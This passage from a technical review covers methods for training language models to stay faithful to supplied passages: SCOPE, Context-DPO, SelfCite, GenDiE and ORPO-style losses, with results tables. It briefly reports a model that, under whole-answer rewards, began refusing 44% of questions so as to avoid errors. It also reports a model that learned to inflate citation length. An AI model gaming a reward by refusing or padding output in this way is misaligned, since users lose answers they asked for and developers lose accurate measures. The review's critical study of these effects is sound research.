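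Repeated evidence causes a similar problem for evidential contribution. The iPhone passages give the announcement date of January 9, 2007 twice. If the two mentions are in separate documents, removing either document leaves the other mention, so the probability of a correct sentence with that date barely drops. A checker that reads all the text would avoid this problem.

Unsupported sentences can also score well. A passage about smartphones may make general praise of smartphones more probable without supporting it. A sentence can combine words from the passages into a false statement. For example, an answer might say that Apple announced the iPhone on June 29, 2007, which is actually when it was released. The passages make that date much more probable, so the sentence could score well on the difference between its probability with and without them. An entailment checker can catch this error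 because it tests whether the passages support the whole claim.

Combining scores from the model's own probabilities with a checker improves accuracy only if the checker is fairly weak. When Bouke added measurements of how the probabilities change without the text, the general entailment model improved from 72.1% to 79.3%, and a version of AlignScore that reads one part of the text at a time from 76.5% to 81.5%. MiniCheck with the full text stayed at about 83%, and the judge did not improve either.

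## Making preference pairs from the model's own answers

Many datasets include reference answers written by people, which can often serve as the better outputs in preference pairs. Worse outputs are harder to get, because they must contain errors that the model can learn from.

Duong and colleagues want the worse output to be as fluent as the model's normal writing and mostly consistent with the input, but to include one or more stretches of text that the input doesn't support. The amoxicillin summary of the pneumonia patient is an example. Training against a garbled summary, or one about a different patient, would teach the model to avoid mistakes it rarely makes. If the record fully supported the worse output, training would make a correct summary less likely.

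Several methods deliberately cause the model to make mistakes, because finding its real ones requires a reliable checker. Ideally, the checker would pick these out from the model's normal answers, but Duong and colleagues judged automatic detection too unreliable.

### Hiding the text

The simplest way to make preference pairs is to hide the passages from the model. Li and colleagues do this for GenDiE's first batch of pairs, which requires questions with passages and reference answers. The model sees only the question and the preceding sentences of the reference answer, and writes the next sentence from memory. This sentence is paired with the reference answer's own next sentence, which is treated as the better of the two.

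The main fault is that the answer the model writes from memory may be right. Asked when the first iPhone came out, a model may well write "June 29, 2007" without seeing any passage, and training would then make it less likely to write a sentence that the passages support. This is why GenDiE needs the loss-reduction filter. The method also can't produce errors that come from misreading a passage, such as copying the announcement date and presenting it as the release date, because the model doesn't see the passages.

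Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, leave the documents in place and impair the model's ability to use them. They identify the attention heads that copy information from the input, known as retrieval heads, and set the attention weights of the top 100 to zero. In Llama 2 models, answers became less faithful as they disabled more of these heads, while disabling other heads at random made no significant difference. The resulting mix of error types resembled that of the models' ordinary errors.

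Huang and colleagues also compared disabling the heads with other ways of making worse answers. It worked better than swapping names or relations in a good answer, which brought only marginal gains, and better than prompting a model to write an unfaithful answer. The worse answers helped more when they came from the model being trained than when they came from another model, which is a good reason to use self-generated data.

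One method fine-tuned the model on both faithful and unfaithful answers, each marked as such, instead of on preference pairs. It then used the "faithful" marker when asking for new answers. On five sets of long-form questions, Llama 2 7B had an average MiniCheck score of 80.0 with this method, compared with 73.0 when fine-tuned on faithful answers alone. On one of the sets, its answers covered fewer of the claims in the reference answers (43.1%, down from 47.9%), but the 13B model showed no such drop.

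### SCOPE: mixing in tokens from a model that can't see the input

SCOPE, the method of Duong and colleagues, hides the input for only some of the tokens. It needs inputs with reference texts, but no checker and no labeled errors. It has four steps:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the first half.
3. For each input in the second half, write a worse text one token at a time, drawing some tokens from the fine-tuned model and others from the original pretrained model, which doesn't see the input.
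4. Train the fine-tuned model with DPO, using the reference text as the better output and the mixed text as the worse one.

In the third step, a mixing rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 determines how often the original model supplies the token:

$$y_t^- \sim \begin{cases} P_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid c,\, y^-_{<t}) & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha \\ P_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid y^-_{<t}) & \text{with probability } \alpha \end{cases}$$

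Here $c$ is the input and $y^-_{<t}$ is the worse text generated so far. Both models take that text as input, so each continues from whatever the other has generated. If the original model generates the start of "amoxicillin", the fine-tuned model will probably complete the word and continue the summary.

Duong and colleagues show how the rate changes the output for one table, which lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, taking office on December 1, 1874:

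| Mixing rate | What the mixed text states |
|---|---|
| 0 | He was the 76th governor, in 1874 (correct) |
| 0.1 | The same, plus that he was the first governor elected by popular vote |
| 0.2 | He was the 19th and final governor, from 1874 to 1876 |
| 0.5 | He was the 7th governor, from December 1974, and also served in Congress |
| 0.8 | A Japanese amateur astronomer discovered something in 1995 |

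The best rates were between 0.4 and 0.6, where the errors are much cruder than at 0.1. The text at 0.1 looks like the ideal worse output, since it adds one plausible claim to a correct sentence, but training went wrong when the rate was too low. The worse texts were then so similar to what the fine-tuned model would write that DPO could widen the gap between the preferred and worse outputs only by lowering the probability of both, and the model began to repeat itself.

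Another likely reason is that many of the "worse" texts at low rates contain no error. At a rate of 0.1, a 20-token sentence has a 12% chance of containing no token from the original model, and many of the tokens it does supply will be harmless, such as "of" after "governor". When the rate was too high, the two texts were so easy to distinguish that the model learned almost nothing, and its scores returned to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

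Duong and colleagues tested SCOPE on four datasets that turn tables or other structured data into text and three summarization datasets. The table compares SCOPE with ordinary fine-tuning on all the data, using Llama 2 7B. The structured-data scores come from an entailment model and also penalize omissions, while the summaries are scored with AlignScore. GPT-4 judged which of the two outputs was more faithful, and the remaining cases were ties.

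| Dataset | Score, fine-tuning | Score, SCOPE | GPT-4 preferred SCOPE | GPT-4 preferred fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (Wikipedia tables) | 46.4 | 51.9 | 35.0% | 17.7% |
| WebNLG (facts from a database) | 79.4 | 83.4 | 29.9% | 14.2% |
| E2E (restaurant data) | 92.6 | 94.6 | 11.0% | 4.2% |
| FeTaQA (questions about tables) | 39.1 | 43.0 | 30.0% | 24.5% |
| SAMSum (chat conversations) | 80.7 | 83.7 | 58.1% | 33.5% |
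| XSum (news) | 56.3 | 65.1 | 61.0% | 36.3% |
| PubMed (medical articles) | 46.9 | 58.2 | 74.5% | 2.8% |

Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B also improved on nearly every dataset, although the 13B model's score on E2E fell from 93.4 to 91.6. Five people compared outputs for 125 ToTTo tables, 25 tables each. They found SCOPE's description more faithful in 40.0% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 15.2%. The rest were ties, including cases where both descriptions had errors, so the test doesn't show how many of SCOPE's descriptions had no errors.

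Some of the gain on news summaries may come from copying. Duong and colleagues note that SCOPE tends to quote the article directly, which is a safe way to be faithful but not always what a reader wants. On XSum, its score on ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap with the reference summaries, fell from 34.9 to 27.6. SCOPE also treats every reference text as the better output, so training rewards anything a reference adds that isn't in the input.

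The gains were smaller for a general assistant than for models specialized in one task. For a Llama 2 7B model trained to follow instructions, SCOPE raised the score from 35.9 to 37.8 on ToTTo and from 84.7 to 86.6 on XSum. The model's average on five general benchmarks barely changed.

Other researchers have adapted the idea. *RAC* (2026) uses the same kind of mixing to produce unfaithful versions of the clarifying questions that a search assistant asks its users. *TrueBrief* (2026) pairs each faithful summary with three worse ones, ranging from slightly to heavily hallucinated, and averages over them in the DPO loss so that training doesn't rely on a single level of error.

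### Altered facts: Context-DPO and Faithfulness-QA

Context-DPO, the training method that Bi and colleagues built on ConFiQA, uses a program to make preference pairs by filling sentence templates with facts from Wikidata. For the question about Bobby Moore, the better output reasons through the altered facts to Željko Komšić, and the worse one, which Bi and colleagues call "stubborn", reasons through the real facts to Charles III. Because the model doesn't generate these outputs itself, the worse ones may not resemble what it would write. But the labels are reliable, and both outputs use the same templates, so style doesn't distinguish the better from the worse.

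After DPO on these pairs, Llama 2 7B gave the passage's answer 35% more often, Llama 3 8B 78%, Mistral 7B 151% and Qwen2 7B 280%. These are relative gains, averaged over the three sets of questions, and they look largest where a model started lowest. On single-fact questions, Qwen2 went from 24.0% to 74.3% and Llama 2 from 61.5% to 92.3%. On the set with every fact altered, Qwen2 went from 10.0% to 54.9%, a relative gain of 449% that raises its average.

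Fine-tuning on only the better outputs raised Qwen2's score on single facts only slightly, from 24.0% to 24.8%. Bi and colleagues conclude that the comparison within each pair teaches faithfulness. This may be right, but such a small effect is strange. Supervised fine-tuning normally changes a model's answers noticeably when the test questions resemble the training data, and in Trust-Align it taught refusal about as well as DPO did. The fine-tuning here may have been too light. A better prompt, with no training, raised Qwen2 to 58.0% but slightly lowered the result for Llama 3.

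The trained models also did well on another dataset, Natural Questions, where they gave the altered passage's answer about 93% of the time, but those passages had swapped names too. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions without supplying passages, scores changed by about two points at most, so the training didn't make the models much less truthful in general. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the method extensively on ordinary retrieval. The method doesn't teach a model to leave out unsupported praise or extra details, an obvious gap for that use, because it only trains the model on which of two answers to give. It also suits only a policy of answering strictly from the supplied text, since every pair rewards repeating a false document.

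Altered facts can still be useful in training data. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning models on questions they could answer without the text made them rely more on memory. To counteract this, it adds ConFiQA, which contains altered facts, to its own training data.

*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, April 2026) is a much larger source, built from 174,640 questions in the SQuAD and TriviaQA datasets. A program finds the name, date or number in the passage that answers the question and replaces it throughout with a random one of the same type and roughly similar length. This worked for 56.7% of the questions and produced 99,094 examples, each with the original and altered versions of the passage and answer. A developer can turn an example into a preference pair by treating the new answer as the better output and the original as the worse one.

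The quality of these examples is uncertain. Ju and colleagues report that all 200 examples in an audit passed every check, but the checks were automatic and mostly repeated what the program had already ensured, such as that the new name appears in the passage. The audited examples all came from SQuAD. The program doesn't change pronouns, and some replacements are absurd. In one passage, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and there is a mention of the "Amritsar White Sox".

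Another published example appears to be broken. It gives "Sri Lanka" as the faithful answer to a question about the rufiyaa, but in the excerpt from the altered passage, the rufiyaa is still the currency of the Maldives. An AI agent carried out the research and drafted the paper under human supervision, and nobody had yet trained a model on the data when the paper came out. Before using the dataset, a developer should run an entailment checker over it and read a sample.

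### SelfCite: rewarding the right citations

A model can also learn to show which sentences of the text support each statement. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, number the sentences in the supplied text, and the model writes the numbers it is citing after each statement. To score a citation, they test how the statement's probability depends on the cited sentences. If $r$ is the statement, $C$ the full text and $E$ the cited sentences, the reward is

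$$\text{reward}(E) = \log P(r \mid E) - \log P(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The score is the sum of two quantities. The first is how far the log-probability drops when the cited sentences are removed from the text, which shows whether those sentences were necessary. The second is the log-probability with only the cited sentences minus the log-probability with the full text, which shows whether they were sufficient. The full-text log-probability cancels because it appears in both quantities with opposite signs.

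Suppose a statement about the iPhone's release date has a log-probability of −4 with the full text, −18 without the cited sentence and −5 with only that sentence. The reward is −5 − (−18) = 13. If the model had cited an irrelevant sentence, the log-probability might be −17 with only that sentence and −4 without it, for a reward of −13.

To make a preference pair, the model first writes an answer with citations. For each statement, it then samples ten alternative sets of citations, and the set with the highest reward replaces the original. The revised answer is the preferred output, and the original is the rejected one. Both contain the same statements, so they differ only in their citations. Chuang and colleagues trained on about 2,000 such pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that saves memory by not using a reference model.

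Chuang and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been trained to cite sources, using 45,000 examples. Its citation F1, as judged by GPT-4o on five sets of tasks with long documents, was 73.8. Training on the preference pairs raised it to 77.9. Choosing the best of ten sets of citations without this training gave 77.5, and doing both gave 79.1. GPT-4o scored 65.6 when prompted to cite its sources. When they replaced the 45,000 examples with ones generated automatically from the model's own probabilities, the model started at 65.7 and reached 71.5 with both steps.

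Better citations make the statements easier for readers to check, but not more faithful. The reward only compares citations for a statement the model has already written, so an unsupported statement stays in the answer with the best citation available. Answer correctness hardly changed with training (69.6 before, 69.8 after).

Chuang and colleagues also tried an easier way to make pairs, and the result shows how much the choice of the worse output matters. They randomly shifted the citations in an answer and trained the model to prefer the original ones. On HotpotQA, one of the five sets, F1 fell from 64.1 to 41.6. They attribute the drop to the random shifts being unlike the model's real mistakes.

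### Sampling alternative next sentences

A model's ordinary mistakes can provide the worse outputs if the developer has a good enough way to find them. The developer gives the model the question, the passages and the beginning of the answer, has it write several possible next sentences, and scores each one with an entailment checker or the model's own probabilities. A high-scoring sentence and a low-scoring one form a pair. GenDiE uses this method after its first round, arranging the sentences in a tree.

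After "The first iPhone came out on June 29, 2007", for instance, one sample might add that Steve Jobs had announced it in January, and another might call it a game-changer. The same model wrote both sentences from the same information, so they differ little in style and the errors are realistic. The method also doesn't need anyone to write the better sentence.

The preference labels are only as good as the scores, which can depend on a sentence's wording as well as on whether the source supports it. A good model also makes too few mistakes to produce many pairs. If 90% of its sentences are supported and its samples are independent, three samples will include both a supported and an unsupported sentence only about 27% of the time. Ten samples raise this to about 65%, but generating and scoring them takes more than three times as much compute.

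### Choosing and cleaning the pairs

Whether to pair whole answers or single sentences depends mainly on the length of the answers and the source of the labels. SCOPE pairs whole outputs, but ToTTo descriptions and XSum summaries are only about a sentence long, so its results there are weak evidence about paragraphs. Huang and colleagues used whole paragraphs successfully, but they knew which answers came from the damaged model and didn't have to judge them. When the labels come from scoring a model's normal answers, sentences are the safer choice because they are easier to judge. However, sentence pairs can't easily teach a model to include an important point it would otherwise leave out.

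Whatever the method, it makes sense to run a checker over both outputs in each pair and keep only pairs where the supplied text supports the better output but not the worse one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, swap the two outputs when the labels show that the supposedly worse one is more accurate, and give extra weight to pairs with a clear difference. With this method, the hallucination rate of Qwen3 8B fell from 42.4% to 8.4%, though the labels record whether an output is true, not whether a document supports it. If there are plenty of pairs, discarding doubtful ones is safer than swapping them, because a checker error then loses one good example instead of teaching the model the opposite of what it should learn.

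Length is the surface cue with the clearest evidence. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) explains that more factual responses tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements, so training with DPO makes answers much shorter. It therefore uses only pairs whose lengths differ by at most 10% and whose shares of correct claims differ by more than 0.1.

SelfCite had the opposite bias, because the best citations were slightly longer than the originals. Without a correction, the model learned to cite more text, and its F1 on HotpotQA fell to 60.5, below its starting point. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the worse outputs, which raised F1 to 71.5. But the problem came back when they used 8,000 pairs instead of 2,000, with citations almost twice as long and an F1 of only 64.4. Developers should therefore track output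 length throughout training, even when the pairs are balanced.

Differences in style are harder to measure. They are a risk in GenDiE's first batch, where people wrote the better sentences and the model wrote the worse ones. One test is to train a small classifier to pick the better output without giving it the supplied text. If the classifier does much better than chance, the pairs contain a cue unrelated to whether the supplied text supports the output.

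Context-DPO's pairs would probably fail this test despite their matching templates. The better answer is always false in the real world, so a model could do well by avoiding true answers without using the passage. To prevent this, a developer can use each question twice, once with the original passage and once with the altered one, which Faithfulness-QA makes possible. For the question about David Soul, "Chicago" is then the better answer in one pair and "Amritsar" in the other, so a model that ignores the passage can't get both right.

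## Training on sentence pairs with GenDiE

GenDiE, Li and colleagues' training method, starts from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, and runs in three rounds. The better sentence in each pair comes from a human answer in the first round and from the model itself in the second and third.

### Questions with several right answers

*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) contains 6,316 questions that have more than one right answer. For example, France had two rulers in 1830 because of a revolution, so a good answer to "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" names both and explains the change. Every question has a list of short answers, usually two to six. A program can search a long answer for the short ones, and the share it finds is a measure of correctness.

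The dataset also has long answers, averaging about 65 words, written by 27 trained annotators. The annotators saw the short answers and related Wikipedia passages, and had to give a source for anything they added. GenDiE's model instead receives five passages that Li and colleagues fetched for each question with a search system, so a human answer can contain facts that none of the five include.

To limit this problem, the researchers kept only the training questions whose five passages contained at least one of the short answers, which was 3,414 of 4,353. This is a low bar, because a question may have three short answers when the passages contain only one. The human answer then probably makes two unsupported claims, and the first round of training treats them as faithful. The 3,414 long answers gave 14,841 sentence items, of which 11,531 remained after filtering.

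### The first round

Each item consists of the question, the five passages, the earlier sentences of the human answer, and the next sentence as the target. In an example from the paper, the question is who won the war between Ethiopia and Italy. The human answer has three sentences, which make three items. In order, they cover the dates of the first war (1895–1896), the Ethiopian army's victory in it after the Battle of Adwa, and Italy's victory in the second war, in the 1930s.

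For the second item, the model reads the question and the sentence giving the date of the first war, but no passages, and writes six candidates for the next sentence. One might say that Italy won, which would make it useful as the worse sentence in a pair. Another might correctly say that Ethiopia won, since the Battle of Adwa is well known.

The loss-reduction ratio then filters out correct candidates. A candidate passes only if the passages reduce its loss by a smaller percentage than they reduce the human sentence's. If the reduction is 50% for the human sentence, a candidate with a 20% reduction passes and one with a 60% reduction fails. At most two of the six candidates are kept, and an item with no valid candidate is presumably dropped.

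Li and colleagues tested the filter by training a first-round model on two random candidates per item instead. On ASQA, filtering raised the T5 checker's score from 62.0 to 63.0, AlignScore from 68.6 to 70.5, and the share of short answers found from 42.8% to 43.1%. All three gains are small. The paper gives two sets of figures for its final model, with T5 scores of 69.2 and 68.5 and shares of 43.6% and 44.7%, so a difference of about a point between two models is weak evidence. The filter still adds little enough work to be worth keeping.

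### The loss

For a better sentence $a$ and a worse sentence $a'$ that follow the same text, training maximizes

$$\log P(a) + \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{P(a)\,(1-P(a'))}{P(a')\,(1-P(a))}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the sentence's probability corrected for length, which is the product of its $n$ token probabilities, raised to the power $1/n$. Its logarithm is the average log-probability that GenDiE uses as a score. In both cases, the model's input includes the question, the passages and the earlier sentences. The weight of the second term is $\lambda$, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5.

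The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second, the discrimination term, compares the odds of the two sentences, where the odds of a probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. Suppose the better sentence has a probability of 0.8 and the worse one 0.6:

- The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4 and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the odds ratio is 2.67.
- The logistic function turns the logarithm of this ratio into 2.67/3.67 = 0.73, whose logarithm is about −0.32. With the weight of 0.5, the discrimination term contributes about −0.16.
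- The first term is log 0.8, or about −0.22.
- The total is about −0.38.

If the probabilities were swapped, the total would be about −1.16, so training can improve it more on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) introduced the discrimination term in *ORPO* to fix a side effect of supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a small model only on preferred responses, the rejected responses became more probable too. The same could easily happen with the sentence about Adwa and a version that gives the victory to the Italian army, because the two share nearly all their words.

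Unlike DPO, this method needs no frozen reference copy of the model. The first term penalizes any drop in the better sentence's probability, which discourages the model from widening the gap by lowering the probability of both sentences. SCOPE had this problem when the worse texts were too similar to the model's own writing.

Hong and colleagues also derive how strongly each pair changes the model. In the example, training pushes the better sentence's log-probability up with a strength of 1.68 and the worse one's down with a strength of 0.34. GenDiE is therefore mostly supervised fine-tuning with a mild penalty, even though its weight of 0.5 is higher than the 0.1 to 0.25 that Hong and colleagues used for their larger models. Dividing by $1-P$ amplifies changes to probable outputs more, by a factor of 5 when $P$ is 0.8 and 1.25 when $P$ is 0.2, although Hong and colleagues mistakenly write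 that it amplifies changes to improbable ones.

Each round makes one pass over its data. Li and colleagues compress the model's original weights and keep them fixed, training only a small set of added weights. They do this on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, so a university group could afford to repeat the experiment.

### Growing a tree of sentences

From the second round on, sentences generated by the model replace the human sentences as targets. The model from the previous round reads the question and the passages and writes three different opening sentences, sampling at random from the more likely tokens. It then writes three possible next sentences for each opening, three for each of those, and so on. A branch ends when the model ends the answer, and the tree stops growing when it reaches a size limit. Four full levels contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 sentences.

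Every finished branch is a complete answer. GenDiE picks the branch that contains the largest share of the known short answers, then compares each sentence on it with its *siblings*, the alternatives the model wrote at the same point. GenDiE keeps the two as a training pair only if the sentence on the chosen branch has the higher average log-probability.

Requiring both conditions is a sensible precaution, because a fluent but wrong sentence can't become a target unless it belongs to the branch with the most correct answers. However, the search for short answers doesn't distinguish between branches that contain the same ones. An answer about the first iPhone that gives the release date and then calls the phone a game-changer scores the same as one that gives the date and then the announcement. Which second sentence becomes a target then depends partly on chance and partly on the model's own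 probabilities.

Li and colleagues call the method "self-evolving", but people supply much of the information. People wrote every target sentence for the first round. In later rounds, the choice of questions and branches depends on short answers that people collected. A company with thousands of documents and customer questions but no known answers couldn't run GenDiE as published. It would have to write some long answers for the first round and find another way to choose branches.

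### Results with greedy decoding

The tests use 948 ASQA questions and all 18,000 questions in ConFiQA, where the passages contain false facts and the "correct" answer is the one in the passage. GenDiE never trains on ConFiQA. The trained models in this table all used greedy decoding:

| Model | ASQA: T5 | ASQA: AlignScore | ASQA: short answers found | ConFiQA: T5 | ConFiQA: passage's answer given |
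|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.5 | 65.3 | 41.9% | 40.7 | 34.6% |
| GenDiE | 69.2 | 73.9 | 43.6% | 70.2 | 73.7% |
| GenDiE, human targets in every round | 64.8 | 71.7 | 42.9% | 59.9 | 65.3% |
| GenDiE, whole answers | 56.5 | 64.5 | 43.1% | 66.2 | 77.9% |
| Prompting only (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 70.4 | 76.9 | 40.3% | 30.8 | 55.1% |

GenDiE beats supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. On ASQA, it gains 11.6 points on T5 and 8.6 on AlignScore without losing correct answers, and on ConFiQA it gives the passage's answer more than twice as often.

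These gains are less impressive given the results in the last row. The instruction-following version of the same model, with two worked examples in its prompt and no further training, was slightly more faithful than GenDiE on ASQA, though it found fewer of the short answers. This prompted model gave the passage's answer to 55.1% of the ConFiQA questions, and to 67.5% when the worked examples came from ConFiQA, which is about 6 points below GenDiE. Supervised fine-tuning on ASQA apparently left the model unusually bad at following altered passages, so a large part of the 39-point gain comes from avoiding that damage.

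It's harder to say how much more faithful GenDiE's answers on ConFiQA are than those from the better prompt, because the gap is 32 points when measured by T5 but only 7 when measured by AlignScore.

GenDiE also did better than Context-DPO on ConFiQA, Context-DPO's own benchmark. Li and colleagues tested the released Context-DPO model, which had been trained on ConFiQA. It gave the passage's answer 70.3% of the time, and on ASQA it found only 35.1% of the short answers, with a T5 score of 61.1. The result is encouraging for training on ordinary questions, since GenDiE learned to follow false passages without training on any. But the comparison is between two finished models, so the gap may reflect differences in their starting points as well as in the methods.

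### Which round does the work

The variants that Li and colleagues tested help to separate the effects of the different steps. This table follows three of them through the rounds:

| Round | ASQA, T5: GenDiE | ASQA, T5: human targets | ASQA, T5: whole answers | ConFiQA, passage's answer: GenDiE | ConFiQA, passage's answer: human targets | ConFiQA, passage's answer: whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
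| 1 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 71.7% | 71.7% | 73.0% |
| 2 | 68.2 | 65.3 | 58.9 | 73.2% | 66.3% | 73.3% |
| 3 | 68.5 | 64.8 | 56.5 | 73.7% | 65.3% | 77.9% |

GenDiE scores 39 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on ConFiQA. The first round of training produced 37 of those points, before the model had trained on any targets it wrote itself. Like supervised fine-tuning, the first round uses human sentences as targets. The main difference is that it also lowers the probability of the worse sentence in each pair, which the model wrote from memory. This teaches the model not to answer from memory, which is the skill ConFiQA tests.

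Self-written targets matter more on ASQA. The first round raised the T5 score by about 5.5 points over supervised fine-tuning, and the second raised it by another 5.2. The third added either 0.3 or 1.0, depending on which of the paper's two figures for the final model is right.

Continuing with human targets worked less well. The variant that used them in every round gained only about 2 points on ASQA after the first round, and fell from 71.7% to 65.3% on ConFiQA. This is the paper's best evidence that a model's own sentences can be better targets than human ones, probably because the model writes its sentences from the five passages, while the annotators worked from other sources. Human answers written from the same five passages might work as well.

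Repetition may also contribute, since the variant trains on the same human sentences three times, while GenDiE trains on new sentences in each later round. Using fresh human answers in every round would separate the two effects, but it would require three times as many human answers.

### Whether the model's own scores are needed

In another test, Li and colleagues used the T5 checker, instead of the model's probabilities, to choose which pairs to keep from the sentences the first-round model had written. After one round on ASQA, the model trained on T5-scored pairs scored higher for faithfulness on T5 itself (70.3 against 68.2) and on AlignScore (73.8 against 73.1), but it found fewer of the short answers (42.3% against 43.6%). On ConFiQA, all the differences were below one point.

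Li and colleagues conclude that the model's self-scoring is reliable, but the result would look the same if the scores hardly mattered. Both versions take their targets from answers that contain many of the known short answers, and both make those targets more probable through the first term of the loss. If most of the benefit comes from that, any reasonable way of picking the worse sentence would give similar results. Either training with randomly chosen siblings or plain supervised fine-tuning on the chosen branches would have shown whether the scores matter, but the paper tests neither.

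Self-scoring saves the cost of annotators. Annotators for *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), which used ASQA, earned $1.50 per example, plus 30 cents if it had three or more passages. At those rates, labeling one answer to each of GenDiE's 3,414 questions would cost about $6,100 per round, and labeling a whole tree of sentences would cost far more. An automatic checker would also avoid nearly all of this cost.

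### Sentences or whole answers

The whole-answer variant uses the same loss and starting model as GenDiE, but it samples, scores and pairs complete answers instead of sentences. Its T5 score on ASQA fell in every round, from 61.0 to 56.5, and ended below that of supervised fine-tuning. It was 2 points behind GenDiE in the first round, where a person had written the better text in every pair, and 12 points behind by the third.

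That pattern supports Li and colleagues' explanation that a model can judge a single sentence more reliably than a complete answer. Working with whole answers does little harm when the labels don't depend on the model's scores, but once they do, the gap widens with each round. Another possible reason is the amount of data, because a four-sentence answer can provide several sentence pairs but only one whole-answer pair for each alternative answer.

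The whole-answer variant gave the passage's answer on ConFiQA more often than GenDiE in all three rounds (77.9% against 73.7% in the last). On ASQA, it found nearly as many of the short answers as GenDiE did (43.1% against 43.6%) and included every short answer for slightly more of the questions (19.2% against 18.6%). Li and colleagues point out that ConFiQA's answers can be as short as a single name, so splitting them into sentences should bring little benefit. This explains why sentence-level training has no advantage there, but not why it does worse. Perhaps choosing complete answers by their correctness trains the model more directly to include the right name. The results favor sentence-level training for keeping long answers supported, but not for every purpose.

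Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) make a second comparison in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, with more models and a different form of training. A model writes eight answers to each question, a checker scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. One version rewards a whole answer for its share of supported sentences, and another rewards each sentence separately. They measured the percentage of sentences in a model's own words that lacked support, averaged over five datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 17.9% before training, 12.5% after training on whole answers and 10.7% after training on sentences.

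Sentence-level rewards also gave the lower error rate for two of the other three models. The exception was the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, where the model trained on whole answers had started to refuse 44% of the questions, which makes errors easy to avoid.

Pham and colleagues also examined how a whole-answer reward affects individual sentences. Some sentences are so empty that the question alone supports them, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Among the empty sentences that training affected, 58.8% became more likely because they appeared in answers that scored well overall. For sentences that were informative, supported and in the model's own words, the figure was 75.5%. The whole-answer reward therefore favored these sentences over empty ones, but not by much.

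Together, the two studies make a fairly good case for sentence-level training on long answers. The advantage is 12 points in the GenDiE experiment and about 2 points in the later one for the same family of model, although the experiments measure different things. The main difference between them may be who provides the labels. A whole-answer reward is tolerable if it comes from a separate checker, but harmful if the model has to judge its own long answers.

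*Mask-DPO* (2025), a method for improving factual accuracy, trains on whole answers without rewarding their incorrect sentences. It samples several answers and labels every sentence as correct or incorrect. It prefers the answer with the larger share of correct sentences, but training ignores the incorrect sentences in the preferred answer and the correct ones in the rejected answer. This avoids growing a tree but requires a reliable label for every sentence, whereas GenDiE only has to compare two sentences at a time.

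### Faithfulness through copying

As with SCOPE's news summaries, some of the gain in faithfulness may come from copying. Pham and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B answered ASQA questions, sentences in its own words were unsupported 3.2 times as often as sentences it copied. They also used DPO to train the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on pairs of whole answers, with the better-supported answer always marked as preferred. After training, the share of words it copied in runs of five or more rose from 38.8% to 53.4%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 56.

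GenDiE's score probably encourages copying too. Once a model starts repeating a sentence from the passages, each following word is easy to predict, so the average log-probability is high. Li and colleagues present an answer about the first iPhone as a success. Pham and colleagues would count its second sentence, which describes Steve Jobs's announcement, as copied, because all but the first three words come from the passage in long unbroken runs.

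The paper on GenDiE doesn't report how much its models copy or how long their answers are, and its main measures can't reveal copying. One of its baselines only copies the most relevant sentences from the passage. Its output is therefore perfectly faithful, and it contains 41.0% of the short answers, less than 3 percentage points below GenDiE. A developer who only wants supported answers may not mind the copying, but anyone who wants the model to explain or combine information should measure it.

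### Reinforcing what is already likely

Because the model scores its own sentences, training may only make it more confident in its existing habits. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this *sharpening*. They point out that self-training can't add information the model lacks, but it can make good answers easier to produce if the model already assigns them high probability. On a set of mathematics problems, correct solutions had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

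He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied rewards based on a model's own confidence, including the average log-probability of an answer, which has the same form as GenDiE's score. They found that such rewards amplify the model's initial preferences. Performance on reasoning problems rose and then fell, and it fell sooner when confidence was a poor guide to correctness.

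Bouke's test showed that a model's plain probabilities are at first a fairly poor guide to support from a passage, and GenDiE's pair selection makes the problem worse. From the second round on, it keeps a pair only if the model already gives the target the higher probability. It therefore discards pairs in which a sentence from the most correct answer scores below its sibling. In those pairs the model's ranking may conflict with the known answers, and the model could learn the most from such conflicts. The loss gives extra weight to wrongly ranked pairs, but each of these rounds starts without any.

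For example, the model might rank unsupported praise above a supported date. If the praise is on the chosen branch, the model will sample it more often in the next round and score it higher. If the date is on the chosen branch, GenDiE discards the pair, and nothing corrects the model's preference for praise.

The human answers limit this effect. They guide the first round, and in later rounds they prevent answers that miss the point from becoming targets. They seem to have been enough in the published experiment. GenDiE's answers became more faithful in every round on both ASQA and ConFiQA, according to two checkers not used in training. The whole-answer variant had the same loss and the same kind of self-scoring, but its T5 score on ASQA fell in every round while its output included more of the short answers. This is roughly what harmful reinforcement would look like, with the known answers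 preserving the facts they covered while the rest of the text became less faithful to the passages.

A developer can reduce the risk by running an entailment checker over the sibling pairs before each round and keeping every pair it approves, including those the model ranks the wrong way round, because those are the errors the discrimination term can correct. The checker's verdicts also show how often the model ranks pairs correctly. If that share falls from one round to the next, the developer should stop training.

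## Repeated training and reinforcement learning

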